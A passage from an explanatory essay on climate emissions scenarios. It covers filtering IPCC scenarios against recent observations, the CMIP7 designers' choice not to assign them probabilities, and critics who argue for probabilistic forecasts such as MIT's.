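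In the 2022 paper, the remaining scenarios all had central warming estimates between 2 and 3 °C, with a median of 2.2 °C. The update uses observations to 2025, a newer energy outlook and 1,318 scenarios from the sixth assessment's database. Its median is 2.1 °C, and no remaining scenario has median warming above 3 °C.

The result depends a good deal on which energy scenario one trusts. In the agency's 2025 outlook, emissions fall by about 1% a year under the Stated Policies Scenario and stay near today's level under the Current Policies Scenario. The first gives median warming of 2.1 °C and the second 2.7 °C. The filter therefore relies on the energy agency's assumptions about what governments will do, which is the hardest thing to predict.

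Filtering removes scenarios that have already failed, such as those in which emissions fell sharply from 2020. It is less reliable for the second half of the century, since two scenarios can have the same emissions in 2050 and very different ones in 2080. Recent data can also mislead. A filter based on the 1999–2012 boom would have favoured the highest scenarios shortly before growth slowed.

The database is also not a random sample of possible futures. Many of the teams that submitted scenarios were studying how to meet climate targets. Scenarios with flat emissions until 2050 and deep cuts afterwards may be common because researchers found them interesting. The median of the scenarios that pass the filter is therefore not a forecast with even odds of being too high or too low.

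CO2 emissions also don't seem to explain most of the gap between Pielke's 2.1 °C and Hausfather's 2.9 °C for the Medium scenario. The median total for Pielke's remaining scenarios is 2,582 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2025 to 2100, only 8% less than Medium's 2,814 billion from 2024. By the TCRE rule, that difference accounts for about 0.1 °C. The other 0.7 °C must come from something else, such as other gases, how the database calculates temperature, or the possibility that the median total and the median temperature belong to different scenarios.

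Pielke's range of 2 to 3 °C also covers only central estimates. Emissions that pass the filter could still cause more than 3 °C of warming if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The CMIP7 designers considered assigning probabilities to their scenarios but decided against it. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite the work of Rennert, Moore, and Liu and Raftery as valuable, but say such forecasts need choices of method and subjective judgments that are "not widely shared across the community." They expect people to regard the High and Very Low scenarios as less likely than those in between, because both are near the limits of what is plausible. They leave more precise judgments to later research.

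Morris and colleagues (2021) reply that users must then judge the scenarios' odds themselves, and that their judgments vary with their interests and how much they understand. Rose, Morris and Gurgel, in *Quantifying uncertainty in global and sub-global socioeconomic and greenhouse gas emissions futures*, similarly object that most published sets of scenarios offer no way to weight them. Even a simple summary involves a weighting. Using the Medium scenario as the forecast gives 2.9 °C, while using the midpoint of the range of the seven medians (1.6 to 3.3 °C) gives about 2.5 °C.

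Rose and colleagues also show that companies or governments planning around one pathway miss the wide range of national emissions compatible with the same climate limit. They sampled economic inputs 400 times while aiming for a 2 °C limit. US emissions in 2050 ranged from about 0.5 to 6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, depending on the inputs and on whether countries could trade emission permits and remove CO2 from the air.

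The critics are right that users assign their own probabilities to scenarios, as they did with IS92a and RCP8.5. The CMIP7 scenario designers can't avoid probabilities entirely either. When they dropped SSP5-8.5 as implausible, they judged its likelihood to be negligible, but they didn't say how low a probability has to be to count as negligible.

But the designers have a point that the probabilities depend on judgments that experts don't share. In MIT's 2021 reference case, which excludes the Paris pledges, greenhouse gas emissions in 2100 have a 90% range of 76 to 118 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, compared with roughly 58 billion today. MIT therefore gave emissions a 95% chance of exceeding the bottom of that range, which is about a third above today's level. Five years later, van Vuuren and colleagues put the top of the plausible range at about a third above today's level, for a set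 of scenarios that includes a rollback of climate policy.

A reasonable compromise is to give probabilities only for inputs with a usable record, such as population, economic growth and the climate's response, and to report a separate range for each climate policy. Morris and colleagues did this in 2021. This approach doesn't give overall odds for 2100, but users who want them need to supply only the odds of each policy. It also makes the forecast easier to check. MIT published separate ranges for emissions and climate in 2009, so readers can see that the climate range was the one that failed.
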